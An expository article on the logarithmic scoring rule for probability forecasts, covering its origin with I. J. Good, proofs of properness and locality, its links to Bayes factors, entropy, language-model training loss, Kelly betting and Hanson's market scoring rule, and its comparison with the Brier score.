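# The Logarithmic Scoring Rule for Probability Forecasts

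## The rule, its origin and why it rewards honest forecasts

The logarithmic scoring rule grades a probability forecast by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1952. Its users now include forecasting websites, weather services, statisticians, operators of prediction markets and engineers who train language models.

A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 80% scores ln 0.8, about -0.22, if it rains. If it stays dry, the score is ln 0.2, about -1.61, because the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of only 20%. A forecaster who gives the correct outcome a probability of 100% gets the highest possible score, ln 1, which is 0.

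A scoring rule is a function that turns a probability forecast and the actual outcome into a number. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened, so 0 is perfect and lower is worse. Log loss is the same number with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The main alternative is the Brier score, a squared error. For a yes/no question it is (1 - p)², where p is the probability given to what happened, and lower is better. An 80% forecast of rain has a Brier score of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. Sign conventions vary, so some figures below have the opposite sign in the original.

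A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster is overconfident if they state probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their knowledge warrants. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

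### Good's fee

*Rational Decisions* (Good, 1952, reprinted 1992) is mostly about how probability bears on rational action, and the scoring rule is a small part of it. The paper came out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in Cambridge in September 1951. In section 8, Good asked how to pay people who supply probabilities. A buyer cannot check a probability directly, since one dry day does not refute an 80% chance of rain. The fee therefore has to depend on both the forecast and the outcome, and it has to encourage accurate estimates.

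Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2000), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, report his answer. If the event occurs, the forecaster receives log(bp), where p is the stated probability and b is a constant. If it does not, the forecaster receives log(b(1 - p)). Since log(bp) is log b + log p, the fee is just the log score plus a flat payment of log b. The flat payment takes care of base rates: the buyer sets it so that someone who merely quotes the average frequency earns nothing in the long run. If the outcomes have base rates x₁, x₂ and so on, that requires

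log b = -(x₁ log x₁ + x₂ log x₂ + ...).

Williamson and colleagues print this sum as the value of b, which looks like a slip, because the average fee is zero only when the sum equals log b. In the town with 30% rainy days, log b is about 0.61. A forecaster who says "30%" every day then gains 0.25 on each dry day and loses 0.59 on each wet one, which averages to zero over all days. A forecaster who says 80% gains 0.39 if it rains and loses 1.00 if it stays dry, so a bold forecast is worth making only for someone who knows more than the base rate.

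The meteorologist Glenn Brier had published his squared-error rule two years earlier, in 1950, to verify weather forecasts. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, credits Good with both the formal notion of a scoring rule and the logarithmic rule. John McCarthy (1956) then characterised all the payment rules that give forecasters an incentive to be honest, and Masanao Toda (1963) applied such rules to the psychological measurement of belief.

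However, a fee can make a forecaster honest without doing much to make him accurate. Noarov imagines an umbrella company that hires a rain expert. The expert can simulate tomorrow's weather as often as he likes, at a fixed cost per run, and stops once another run would cost more than it adds to his expected fee. Tripling all the payments doesn't change how honest he is, but it leads him to run more simulations.

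### Why the honest answer scores best

The obvious score, one proportional to the stated probability, rewards exaggerated forecasts. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a forecasting website, illustrates the problem by asking whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says one in six, or about 17%. The table compares that answer with a more extreme one and a less extreme one.

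| Forecast for a six | Proportional score, no six | Proportional score, six | Average | Log score, no six | Log score, six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 | -0.05 | -3.00 | -0.54 |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.72 | -0.19 | -1.77 | -0.45 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 | -0.36 | -1.20 | -0.50 |

(Metaculus gives the last average as -0.51, a rounding error that does not affect the order.) Under the proportional rule the forecaster does better by saying 5% than by telling the truth, and better still by saying 0%, which averages 0.83. Someone who believes p and states q expects a score of pq + (1 - p)(1 - q). As q varies, this is a straight line with slope 2p - 1, so its highest point is at one end. Anyone who thinks the event less likely than not therefore gets the highest expected score by saying 0%, and anyone who thinks it more likely than not gets it by saying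 100%. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list absolute error among the possible losses for a probability forecast. Absolute error is one minus the proportional score, so it has the same defect.

Under the log score the honest 17% comes out ahead, and this has nothing to do with the numbers chosen. A scoring rule is strictly proper when a forecaster's expected score is best only if the stated probabilities are the believed ones. To see that the log score qualifies on a yes/no question, suppose again that the forecaster believes p and states q. The expected score is

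E(q) = p ln q + (1 - p) ln(1 - q).

Differentiating with respect to q gives

E′(q) = p/q - (1 - p)/(1 - q) = (p - q) / (q(1 - q)).

This is zero only at q = p. The second derivative, -p/q² - (1 - p)/(1 - q)², is negative for all q between 0 and 1, so q = p is the only maximum. If the forecaster is certain the event will happen (p = 1), the expected score is ln q, which is highest at q = 1. If the forecaster is certain it won't (p = 0), the expected score is ln(1 - q), which is highest at q = 0.

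With more than two outcomes, the quickest proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x - 1, where equality holds only at x = 1. The expected gain from stating the q's instead of the believed p's is the sum of pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). That is at most the sum of pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ - 1), which cannot exceed zero because the q's add up to no more than 1 over the outcomes the forecaster thinks possible. Stating any q's that differ from the p's therefore lowers the forecaster's expected score.

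The proof assumes that the forecaster wants only to maximise their expected score. A prize for first place changes that incentive. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes leading a football prediction contest in the mathematics department at York with a few matches to go. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Someone in second or third place is instead tempted to exaggerate and hope for luck. MacKay's remedy is to collect all the forecasts in advance.

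### Scoring only what happened

The Brier score and infinitely many other rules are also strictly proper, so properness alone cannot be the reason for preferring the log score. The log score stands out because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, regardless of how the forecaster divided the rest among the other outcomes.

With three or more possible outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper local rule, up to scaling and added constants. A rule is local if the score depends only on which outcome i occurs and on its stated probability qᵢ. If such a rule is strictly proper, the score must be a ln qᵢ + cᵢ, where a is a positive number shared by all outcomes and the constants cᵢ do not depend on the forecast.

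Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved a version of this in 1966, for a single differentiable function f applied to every outcome. McCutcheon gives a short proof in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019). It uses three outcomes with believed probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and forecast probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃. The expected score is p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(q₃). The q's must sum to 1, so raising q₁ slightly while holding q₂ fixed means lowering q₃ by the same amount. At the honest forecast, no such shift can raise the expected score, so p₁f′(p₁) = p₃f′(p₃). By the same reasoning, both equal p₂f′(p₂). This must hold for every possible set of beliefs, so x f′(x) must equal the same constant a for all x between 0 and 1. Then f′(x) = a/x, and f(x) is a ln x plus a constant.

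McCutcheon also showed that differentiability need not be assumed. If f always rises with the probability given to the truth, strict properness already implies that f is differentiable. For continuous quantities such as temperature, where a forecast is a probability density, *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) credits the corresponding result to Bernardo (1979) and Dawid (2007). The paper also shows that a looser definition of "local", which lets the score depend on the density's slope and curvature at the outcome as well as its height there, allows a large class of other proper rules.

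With only two outcomes, the theorem's locality condition excludes nothing, because the probability of "yes" determines the probability of "no" and every rule is therefore local. The argument above then yields only p f′(p) = (1 - p) f′(1 - p), which the Brier score also satisfies. A strictly proper rule need not even be continuous. McCutcheon constructs a discontinuous one by taking the Brier score and adding a penalty of 3 when the forecast gave the true outcome a probability below one third, and 1 when that probability was between one third and two thirds. So locality gives no reason to choose the log score for yes/no questions, which make up much of practical forecasting.

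With three outcomes, the choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster scores best. MacKay imagines that several people forecast whether Brazil will win, draw or lose against Ghana, and that Brazil wins. For more than two outcomes, he defines the Brier score as half the sum of the squared errors, which equals (1 - p)² when there are only two.

| Forecaster | Win | Draw | Loss | Log score | Brier score |
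|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% | -0.69 | 0.19 |
| D | 55% | 45% | 0% | -0.60 | 0.20 |

D gave the actual result more probability and has the better log score. But C has the better Brier score, because it spread the remaining 50% over two wrong outcomes while D put 45% on one of them, and squaring penalizes one large error more than two smaller ones. MacKay finds this rather unfair, since neither the draw nor the loss happened.

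McCutcheon gives two arguments that a forecast's score should depend only on the probability it gave to what happened. In the first, someone tosses a coin of uncertain bias and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die, also of uncertain bias. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%. Amy thinks the die has a one in three chance of a six and Beatrice thinks one in two, so their forecasts for heads, tails-then-six and tails-then-no-six are (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) and (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier score is 0.0700 and Beatrice's is 0.0675. Lower scores are better, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. The second argument is that, under Bayes' theorem, an observation supports a hypothesis in proportion to the probability the hypothesis gave that observation. If a measure of accuracy is to agree with this support, it can depend only on that probability.

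In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proposed that if two different forecasts are equally inaccurate, the forecast midway between them should be more accurate than either. His case rests on a hypothetical pill that randomly nudges a person's probability for the truth up or down, which seems unwise to take. The log score meets Joyce's condition for two outcomes but not for three. McCutcheon replies that, with three outcomes, a pill that only moves probability between the false outcomes carries no risk of moving anyone away from the truth. Joyce later treated the condition as optional.

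Reinhard Selten (1998) argued that if one of two theories is right, the expected penalty for holding the wrong one should be the same whichever theory is right. The Brier score has this symmetry and the log score lacks it. But the Brier score has a fault that seems more serious than lacking this symmetry, because its ranking of forecasters can depend on how an examiner groups the questions. McCutcheon gives an example in which one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, another gives 1/3 and 4/5, both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. Adding up the Brier scores city by city, where lower is better, puts the second forecaster ahead, 0.48 to 0.50. Scoring the four combinations of weather as one question puts the first ahead, 0.38 to 0.42. The log score favours the second forecaster by the same margin under both groupings.

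The strongest objection to the log score is that it gives no credit for near misses. Suppose the possible outcomes are cold, cool, mild and warm, and the day turns out warm. One forecaster said 30% warm and 70% mild, and another said 30% warm and 70% cold. Both get a log score of -1.20, although the first forecast was more useful for deciding what to wear. Edward Epstein's ranked probability score of 1969, which Williamson and colleagues describe, does give credit for closeness. On its scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, the first forecaster gets 0.84 and the second 0.51. This is a good reason to give up locality where outcomes have a natural order and being nearly right has practical value. It is not a reason to prefer the Brier score, which is 0.49 for both forecasters. In the football example, where a draw is closer to a win than a loss is, Epstein's rule gives D 0.90 and C 0.86, the same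 order as the log score.

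## What the score measures: evidence, information and betting gains

Log scores add up across predictions, and most of what they mean follows from this.

### Adding up predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, derives the rule in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* by requiring that a forecaster's total score be the same whether she forecasts events one at a time or together. In his example, a light flashes red, green or blue each time someone presses a button. A forecaster gives green 60% for the first flash, and it is green. She then gives blue 25% for the second, and it is blue. She could instead have made a single forecast for both flashes, giving green-then-blue 60% × 25% = 15%. The total log score is the same either way, since ln 0.60 + ln 0.25 = -0.51 - 1.39 = -1.90 = ln 0.15.

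Apart from a change of scale, the logarithm is the only smooth function of the winning probability that turns products into sums. If f(xy) = f(x) + f(y) for all probabilities x and y, then differentiating with respect to x gives y f′(xy) = f′(x). Setting x = 1 gives y f′(y) = f′(1). Since f′(1) is a constant, a, integrating gives f(y) = a ln y + c. Setting x = y = 1 in the original equation gives f(1) = 0, so c = 0.

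This derivation relies on locality, since Yudkowsky assumes, before he mentions additivity, that only the probability of the winning colour counts. Additivity then replaces the strict properness used in McCutcheon's proof. It also gives a reason to use the log score for yes/no questions, which locality alone did not. Two yes/no questions together make one question with four outcomes, and only a logarithmic rule is local and gives the same total whether the questions are scored separately or together.

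Yudkowsky describes an alternative to the logarithmic rule that pays one dollar minus the squared error of the bet on the winning colour. He calls this rule proper, which is true for two colours but not for three. Suppose red, green and blue have true chances of 50%, 20% and 30%. An honest report earns 60.0 cents on average, but a report of about 61%, 3% and 35% earns 61.3 cents. The Brier score avoids this problem by also counting the squared errors on the losing colours. The mistake does not affect his argument for the logarithm.

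A somewhat overconfident forecaster can get a higher total log score than a perfectly calibrated one. Suppose someone answers ten yes/no questions by saying 50% every time. Her total is -6.93 whatever happens. Someone else gives 90% to the answer he favours on each question and gets eight right. He is overconfident, but his total is higher, at -5.45. If he had said 80% each time, it would have been -5.00.

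The essay's main lesson is about theories compatible with everything. Yudkowsky imagines an experiment whose result is a whole number from 0 to 99. A precise theory gives 51 a probability of 90%. A vague theory gives 90% to the fifties as a group, or 9% to each number. A mistaken theory gives 90% to the numbers from 0 to 9 as a group. Each of these theories divides its remaining 10% evenly among the other numbers. Someone with no idea gives every number 1%.

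| Theory | Probability of 51 | Log score if 51 | Log score if 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 90% | -0.11 | -6.90 |
| Vague | 9% | -2.41 | -2.41 |
| No idea | 1% | -4.61 | -4.61 |
| Mistaken | 0.1% | -6.80 | -6.80 |

In a loose sense, both the precise and the vague theory predicted 51 with 90% confidence, but the precise one assigned it ten times the probability. The third row represents a person who could explain any result equally well. Yudkowsky writes, "If you are equally good at explaining any story, you have zero knowledge." The last column shows the risk of the precise theory.

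A low score counts against a theory only if a rival theory gave the outcome a higher probability. For example, the theory that a coin is fair gives any particular sequence of twenty tosses a probability of about one in a million, for a log score of -13.9, so it gets this low score whichever sequence comes up.

### Comparing statistical models

The same addition gives statisticians a way to compare models. Suppose a model predicts each observation from the ones before it. By the rule for joint probabilities,

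ln P(y₁, ..., yₙ) = ln P(y₁) + ln P(y₂ | y₁) + ... + ln P(yₙ | y₁, ..., yₙ₋₁).

Each term on the right is the log score of a one-step-ahead forecast, and the left side is the log of the probability that the model gave the whole data set. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) starts from this identity. If two models predict the same data, the difference between their total log scores is the log of the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave the data. Multiplying the prior odds between the models by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing the data.

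Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads. Under model A the coin is fair, so the sequence has a probability of 1/16. Model B starts with every possible bias equally likely and is updated after each toss. It gives the four results probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, which multiply to 1/20. The total log scores are -2.77 for A and -3.00 for B. The gap of 0.22 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 1.25 in favour of A. If the next four tosses are all heads, the Bayes factor over all eight tosses is about 3.6 in favour of B.

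In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid made sequential forecasting the basis of a general method, which he called prequential analysis, from "predictive" and "sequential". The analyst judges a model by its accumulated loss on forecasts made one at a time, each based only on earlier data. As Peter Grünwald explains in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, Dawid's method also works with losses other than log loss. Log loss is special because its accumulated total has a direct meaning as evidence.

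We still have to weigh the evidence against prior probabilities. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a coin is fixed to produce some particular sequence of ten tosses. After any ten tosses, the theory that the coin was fixed to produce exactly that sequence has a Bayes factor of 1,024 over the theory that the coin is fair. But the 1% was spread across 1,024 possible sequences, so the probability that the coin is fixed remains 1%.

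A model's prior also affects its score, because its first forecasts depend on little else. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 points from a straight line with noise and compared a flat line, a straight line and a quadratic curve. With a moderate prior on the slope, the straight line scored highest, at -156.3, and the flat line scored -158.8. With an extremely vague prior, the straight line's score on the same data dropped to -160.8, which favoured the flat line by a Bayes factor of about 7. They suggest fitting each model to some of the data, for example 10%, before scoring starts. When they did this, the straight line scored highest under all three priors they tried. This seems sensible when there is little confidence in the prior, though the total is then no longer the log probability of the full data set.

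### Surprisal, entropy and the ignorance score

Information theory has its own names for these quantities. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the log of its probability, so it equals the log loss of someone who forecast that probability. Entropy is the expected log loss of a forecaster who states the true probabilities p:

H(p) = -(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ...).

Cross-entropy is the expected log loss of a forecaster who states q when the true probabilities are p. It is the same sum with ln qᵢ in place of ln pᵢ. To see how the two relate, write -ln qᵢ as -ln pᵢ + ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) and average over the outcomes:

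expected log loss = H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + ...

D(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra expected loss from stating q instead of p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, which is what it means for the log score to be strictly proper. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) gives both this divergence and the corresponding penalty for the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities.

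Suppose the chance of rain in a town is 30% every day. The entropy is 0.61, equal to the flat payment log b in Good's fee. A forecaster who says 50% every day has an expected log loss of 0.69, and the 0.08 above the entropy is the KL divergence. These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. A forecast that gives the actual outcome 50% has a loss of one bit, and each further halving of that probability adds another bit.

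Weather forecasters call log loss in bits the ignorance score. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, explain it as the length of a message. Two people share a forecast, and one of them later learns the outcome and sends it to the other. To keep the message short, they agree in advance on short codes for likely outcomes and long codes for unlikely ones. If the forecast gives sun 1/2, cloud 1/4, rain 1/8 and snow 1/8, they can use the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. The lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which equal minus the base-2 logarithm of each probability. The ignorance score is the number of bits the recipient still needs, after reading the forecast, to learn the outcome.

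Roulston and Smith apply this to whether the temperature at Heathrow airport will be above or below average for the time of year. Without a forecast, ignorance is 1 bit. The European weather centre runs many simulations from slightly different starting conditions, so a forecaster can count how many come out warm. If they all did, a simple count would give cold a probability of zero, and the forecast's ignorance would be infinite if the day turned out cold. To avoid this, Roulston and Smith add one imaginary simulation and split it equally between warm and cold. With 50 simulations, all warm, cold then gets a probability of about 1%, and the forecast's ignorance on a cold day is 6.7 bits.

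Nobody knows the true probabilities of the weather, so nobody can calculate the entropy or tell how far a forecast is from perfect. Comparing two forecasters on the same days avoids this problem because the entropy is the same for both. Subtracting one forecaster's expected loss from the other's cancels the entropy and leaves only the difference in KL divergence.

### How developers train language models

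A language model forecasts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average of -log P(next token | earlier tokens) over a huge collection of text. This average log loss, which developers usually call cross-entropy loss, is the objective given in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026).

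Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 as each one comes up. Their scores are 1, 2 and 3.32 bits, which add up to 6.32 bits, or an average of 2.11 bits per token. The probability of the whole text is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1/80, and minus its base-2 logarithm is also 6.32.

Developers often report this average as perplexity, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the standard measure in pretraining. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, here about 4.3. On average, the model did as well as someone choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. Because models divide text into tokens differently, their perplexities may not be comparable. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text gives a fairer comparison. If the three tokens took up 12 bytes, the loss would be 0.53 bits per byte.

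The message-length interpretation also applies to language models. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, note that arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can compress any text to within 2 bits of a language model's total log loss on that text. On a long document 2 bits is negligible, so a model with lower loss is also a better compressor. Conversely, Mazor and colleagues prove that any compression method that preserves alphabetical order can be used to build a language model whose expected loss is no greater than the method's average compressed length.

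In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used this connection to study English. A model's average log loss cannot be lower than the entropy of the text it predicts, so the loss is an upper limit on that entropy. They measured the loss of four models on text from the web and found that it kept falling as they gave the models more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. They also compared each model's actual loss with its expected loss, calculated as if the model's probabilities were right. The two agreed closely for three of the models over long contexts. For the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the expected loss was lower than the actual loss, which suggests overconfidence.

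Locality gives the log score a practical advantage for text. The Brier score for a whole document would require the probability of every possible document, and the number of those is astronomically large. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, instead applied the Brier score to one token at a time. They report that switching to it from log loss, with no other changes, could substantially improve translation and summarisation. The Brier score can therefore also work for text, but log loss is the one for which the token scores add up to the score for the whole text.

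### What a better score is worth to a bettor

In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs connected information to gambling. Suppose a bookmaker returns oᵢ dollars for each dollar bet on outcome i. A bettor divides her whole bank among the outcomes and puts a fraction qᵢ on outcome i. If i happens, her bank is multiplied by qᵢoᵢ, so the log of her wealth changes by

ln qᵢ + ln oᵢ.

The first term is the log score of the forecast q. A rival who divides his bank in fractions rᵢ at the same odds gets ln rᵢ + ln oᵢ. The odds cancel, so the gap in log wealth changes by ln qᵢ - ln rᵢ, the difference between their log scores. If the two bettors start with equal banks, the ratio of their banks always equals the Bayes factor between their forecasts. In the coin example with seven heads and one tail, someone who bet using model B's probabilities would have about 3.6 times as much money as someone who used model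 A's.

If a bettor wants the highest expected log wealth, the fraction of her bank she puts on each outcome should equal the probability she actually gives it. The odds add the same amount to her expected log wealth however she divides the bank, so she only has to maximise her expected log score. MacKay works through a bet at even odds on a biased coin. If heads has a 60% chance, the best plan is to bet 20% of the bank on heads. Putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails has the same effect, since either way the bank grows by a fifth on heads and shrinks by a fifth on tails. In the long run, the bank grows by about 2% per toss.

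If the bookmaker sets fair odds from his own probabilities g, so that oᵢ = 1/gᵢ, the bettor's log growth is her log score minus his. Its expected value is D(p‖g) - D(p‖q). *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems, explains that growth is positive when the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. A real bookmaker also takes a margin. If he shortens all the odds by a factor of 1.05, a bettor who stakes her whole bank loses 0.049 nats of log growth per bet, so her average log score has to exceed his by more than that for her bank to grow.

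Roulston and Smith show that a bookmaker with a better Brier score than a gambler can still lose money to him. Suppose an event has a true chance of 25%. The bookmaker says 5% and the gambler says 47.5%. The bookmaker has the better expected Brier score, 0.228 against 0.238, because his forecast is slightly closer to the true chance. But his expected ignorance is higher, at 1.14 bits against the gambler's 0.97. If they keep betting at the bookmaker's odds, the gambler's bank grows in the long run by about 12.5% per bet.

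This gives the log score a concrete meaning, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a comparison of ways to combine forecasts, uses the score for that reason. However, the argument assumes bettors who reinvest their winnings and care about long-run growth. Even they often bet less than the Kelly amount, because betting too much is costly when they have overestimated their advantage. The professional gambler Bill Benter, for example, bet only a fraction of it.

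The Brier score also has a practical meaning for one-off decisions. Suppose a council can grit the roads at a cost C to avoid a loss L if they freeze. It should grit when the chance of freezing is above C/L. Roulston and Smith report that if different users' values of C/L are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average result from following a forecaster's advice is equivalent to that forecaster's Brier score. The log score corresponds to a spread with more users near 0 and 1. The score that better reflects a forecast's usefulness therefore depends on its users' values of C/L.

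### Hanson's market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson turned the log score into a way to run a prediction market, where people trade on the probability of an event. In Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, a sponsor posts starting probabilities and anyone may change them. Each trader receives the score of the new probabilities minus the score of the ones they replaced. If outcome i happens, a trader who moved its price from pᵢ to pᵢ′ therefore gets

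b ln(pᵢ′ / pᵢ),

where b is a constant that the sponsor chooses. The payment is negative if the trader lowered the price of what happened. A trader who cares only about expected profit, and who trades once, does best by moving the prices to their own probabilities.

Traders see this as buying and selling shares, where a share in outcome i pays $1 if i happens. Let sᵢ be the number of shares sold so far. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, give the cost function and the prices:

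C(s) = b ln(e^(s₁/b) + ... + e^(sₙ/b)), pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/b) / (e^(s₁/b) + ... + e^(sₙ/b)).

A trader who changes the totals from s to s′ pays C(s′) - C(s). Taking the logarithm of the price formula gives b ln pᵢ = sᵢ - C(s). If outcome i occurs, the trader's profit is the number of winning shares bought minus the cost of the trade, which is (sᵢ′ - sᵢ) - (C(s′) - C(s)) = b ln(pᵢ′/pᵢ).

For example, suppose a yes/no market has b = $100 and a starting price of 50 cents. A trader who raises "yes" to 80 cents buys 138.63 shares for $91.63. If the answer is yes, the shares pay $138.63 and the profit is $47.00, which is 100 ln(0.8/0.5). If the answer is no, the trader loses the $91.63.

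The amount the sponsor owes doesn't grow with the number of traders, because the intermediate prices cancel when the payments for successive moves are added together. The total is b ln(final price / starting price), using the prices of the outcome that happens. The final price cannot exceed 1, so if all n outcomes start at 1/n, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n, or $69.31 in the example. This maximum loss is b times the entropy of the starting prices, so the sponsor is in effect paying for information at a fixed rate of b dollars per nat.

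Hanson chose the logarithm mainly because it works well for combinations of events. If someone bets that it will rain on Tuesday given that it rains on Monday, the price of rain on Monday stays the same. Hanson proved that, with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property. The maximum loss also stays manageable. A race with ten horses has about 3.6 million possible finishing orders, but the sponsor can lose at most 15.1b. However, Chen and colleagues proved that exact prices are #P-hard to compute as the number of horses grows, even if traders may bet only on a given horse finishing in a given position. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Chen and colleagues proposed an approximate method for such markets that still limits the sponsor's loss.

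## How it punishes overconfidence compared with the Brier score

On a single yes/no question, the log score and the Brier score always rank forecasters in the same order, because both improve as the probability given to the actual outcome rises. They penalise mistakes by different amounts, so their rankings can differ when scores are added up over several questions.

| Probability given to what happened | Log loss | Brier score |
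|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.980 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.998 |

Log loss rises by 2.30 each time the probability given to the actual outcome falls tenfold, without limit. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, and a forecaster who was 90% sure of the wrong answer already scores 0.81. Being 99.9% sure of it instead of 99% adds only 0.018 to the Brier score.

Suppose two people choose the same answers to ten questions and get nine right, but one says 99.9% every time and the other says 70%. The more confident forecaster has the better total Brier score, 1.00 against 1.30, because her stated probability was 10 percentage points away from their 90% success rate and the other forecaster's was 20 points away. But her log loss is worse, 6.92 against 4.41, because she gave a chance of one in a thousand to a mistake that happened once in ten questions. Someone who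 said 50% every time would have almost the same log loss as her (6.93).

### What a miscalibrated forecast costs

Stating a probability other than the true one raises the expected penalty by the KL divergence under the log score and by the squared difference between the two probabilities under the Brier score. In each row below, the two probabilities differ by 9 percentage points.

| True chance | Stated probability | Extra log loss | Extra Brier score |
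|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 0.016 | 0.0081 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.031 | 0.0081 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.144 | 0.0081 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.071 | 0.0081 |

Under the log score, forecasting 99% when the true probability is 90% raises the expected penalty nearly nine times as much as forecasting 59% when the true probability is 50%. The increase is also about twice that from the reverse error, forecasting 90% when the true probability is 99%.

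The log score punishes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score, especially near 0% and 100%, because its expected loss curves more sharply. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the slope of the expected loss is (q - p)/(q(1 - q)) for the log score and 2(q - p) for the Brier score. At q = p, the second derivative, which measures curvature, is 1/(p(1 - p)) for the log score and 2 for the Brier score. The log score's curvature is therefore 4 when p is 50%, about 11 at 90% and about 101 at 99%.

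When the true probability is p and the forecast is q, a small error d = q − p adds about half the curvature times d² to the expected penalty. For a forecast of 59% when the true probability is 50%, this gives 0.0162, close to the exact figure of 0.0165. For larger errors near 0 or 1, the added penalty depends on the slope at every point x between p and q, which is the gap x − p divided by x(1 − x). If someone forecasts 99% when the true probability is 90%, the gap is widest near 99%, where the division multiplies it by about 100. If someone forecasts 90% when the true probability is 99%, the gap is widest near 90%, where the division multiplies it by only about 11, so the added penalty is smaller.

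The difference between the two rules grows over many questions. Saying 99.9% when 99% is right adds an expected 14.1 nats to a forecaster's total log loss over 1,000 questions, about as much as the log loss from answering 50% on 20 of them. It adds an expected 0.08 to the total Brier score, about a third of the score for a single 50% answer. Both rules discourage the exaggeration, but it would be very hard to notice from the Brier score.

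### Selten's objections

Selten, who argued for the Brier score in 1998, thought the log score was far too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance scores 2.30 worse than one who gave it a 1 in 100 chance, although both thought it very unlikely.

The best defense of the logarithmic score is that probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 call for different bets and precautions. If a flood would do $100,000 of damage, a $500 barrier that prevents it is worth buying at 1 in 100, when the expected damage is $1,000, but not at 1 in 1,000, when the expected damage is $100. The fair odds against the flood are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, and a bookmaker who confused them would lose a lot of money. Large penalties are also rare if the event really is unlikely. Saying one in a million when the true chance is 1 in 1,000 adds 0.006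 nats to the expected penalty, slightly more than saying 55% for a fair coin does.

Still, Selten's concern is reasonable for short series of questions, where one surprise can decide the ranking. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that mistakes in recording outcomes make this worse. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, events with a 0.1% chance will appear to happen about 1.1% of the time. A forecaster who honestly says 0.1% then loses 0.016 nats more per question than one who says 1.1%. Such error rates are realistic, since one automated method of settling questions was wrong 1–5% of the time.

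Selten also objected that the log score is insensitive to the rest of a forecast once the forecaster assigns zero probability to a possible event. The expected loss is then infinite, however rarely the event occurs. Two forecasters who both make this mistake get the same expected score, even if one is much better informed.

The defence of the logarithmic score's infinite penalty is that a probability of zero is an extreme claim. Under Bayes' theorem, no later evidence can raise it, and a bettor who divides her whole bank according to her probabilities loses everything if an event she gave zero probability happens. Someone who means "extremely unlikely" can say one in a million. This defence works well when a person chose to say zero, but less well when the zero comes from a simple count, as with 50 weather simulations that all come out warm. The forecaster then needs to adjust the count,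 or the scoring system needs a floor.

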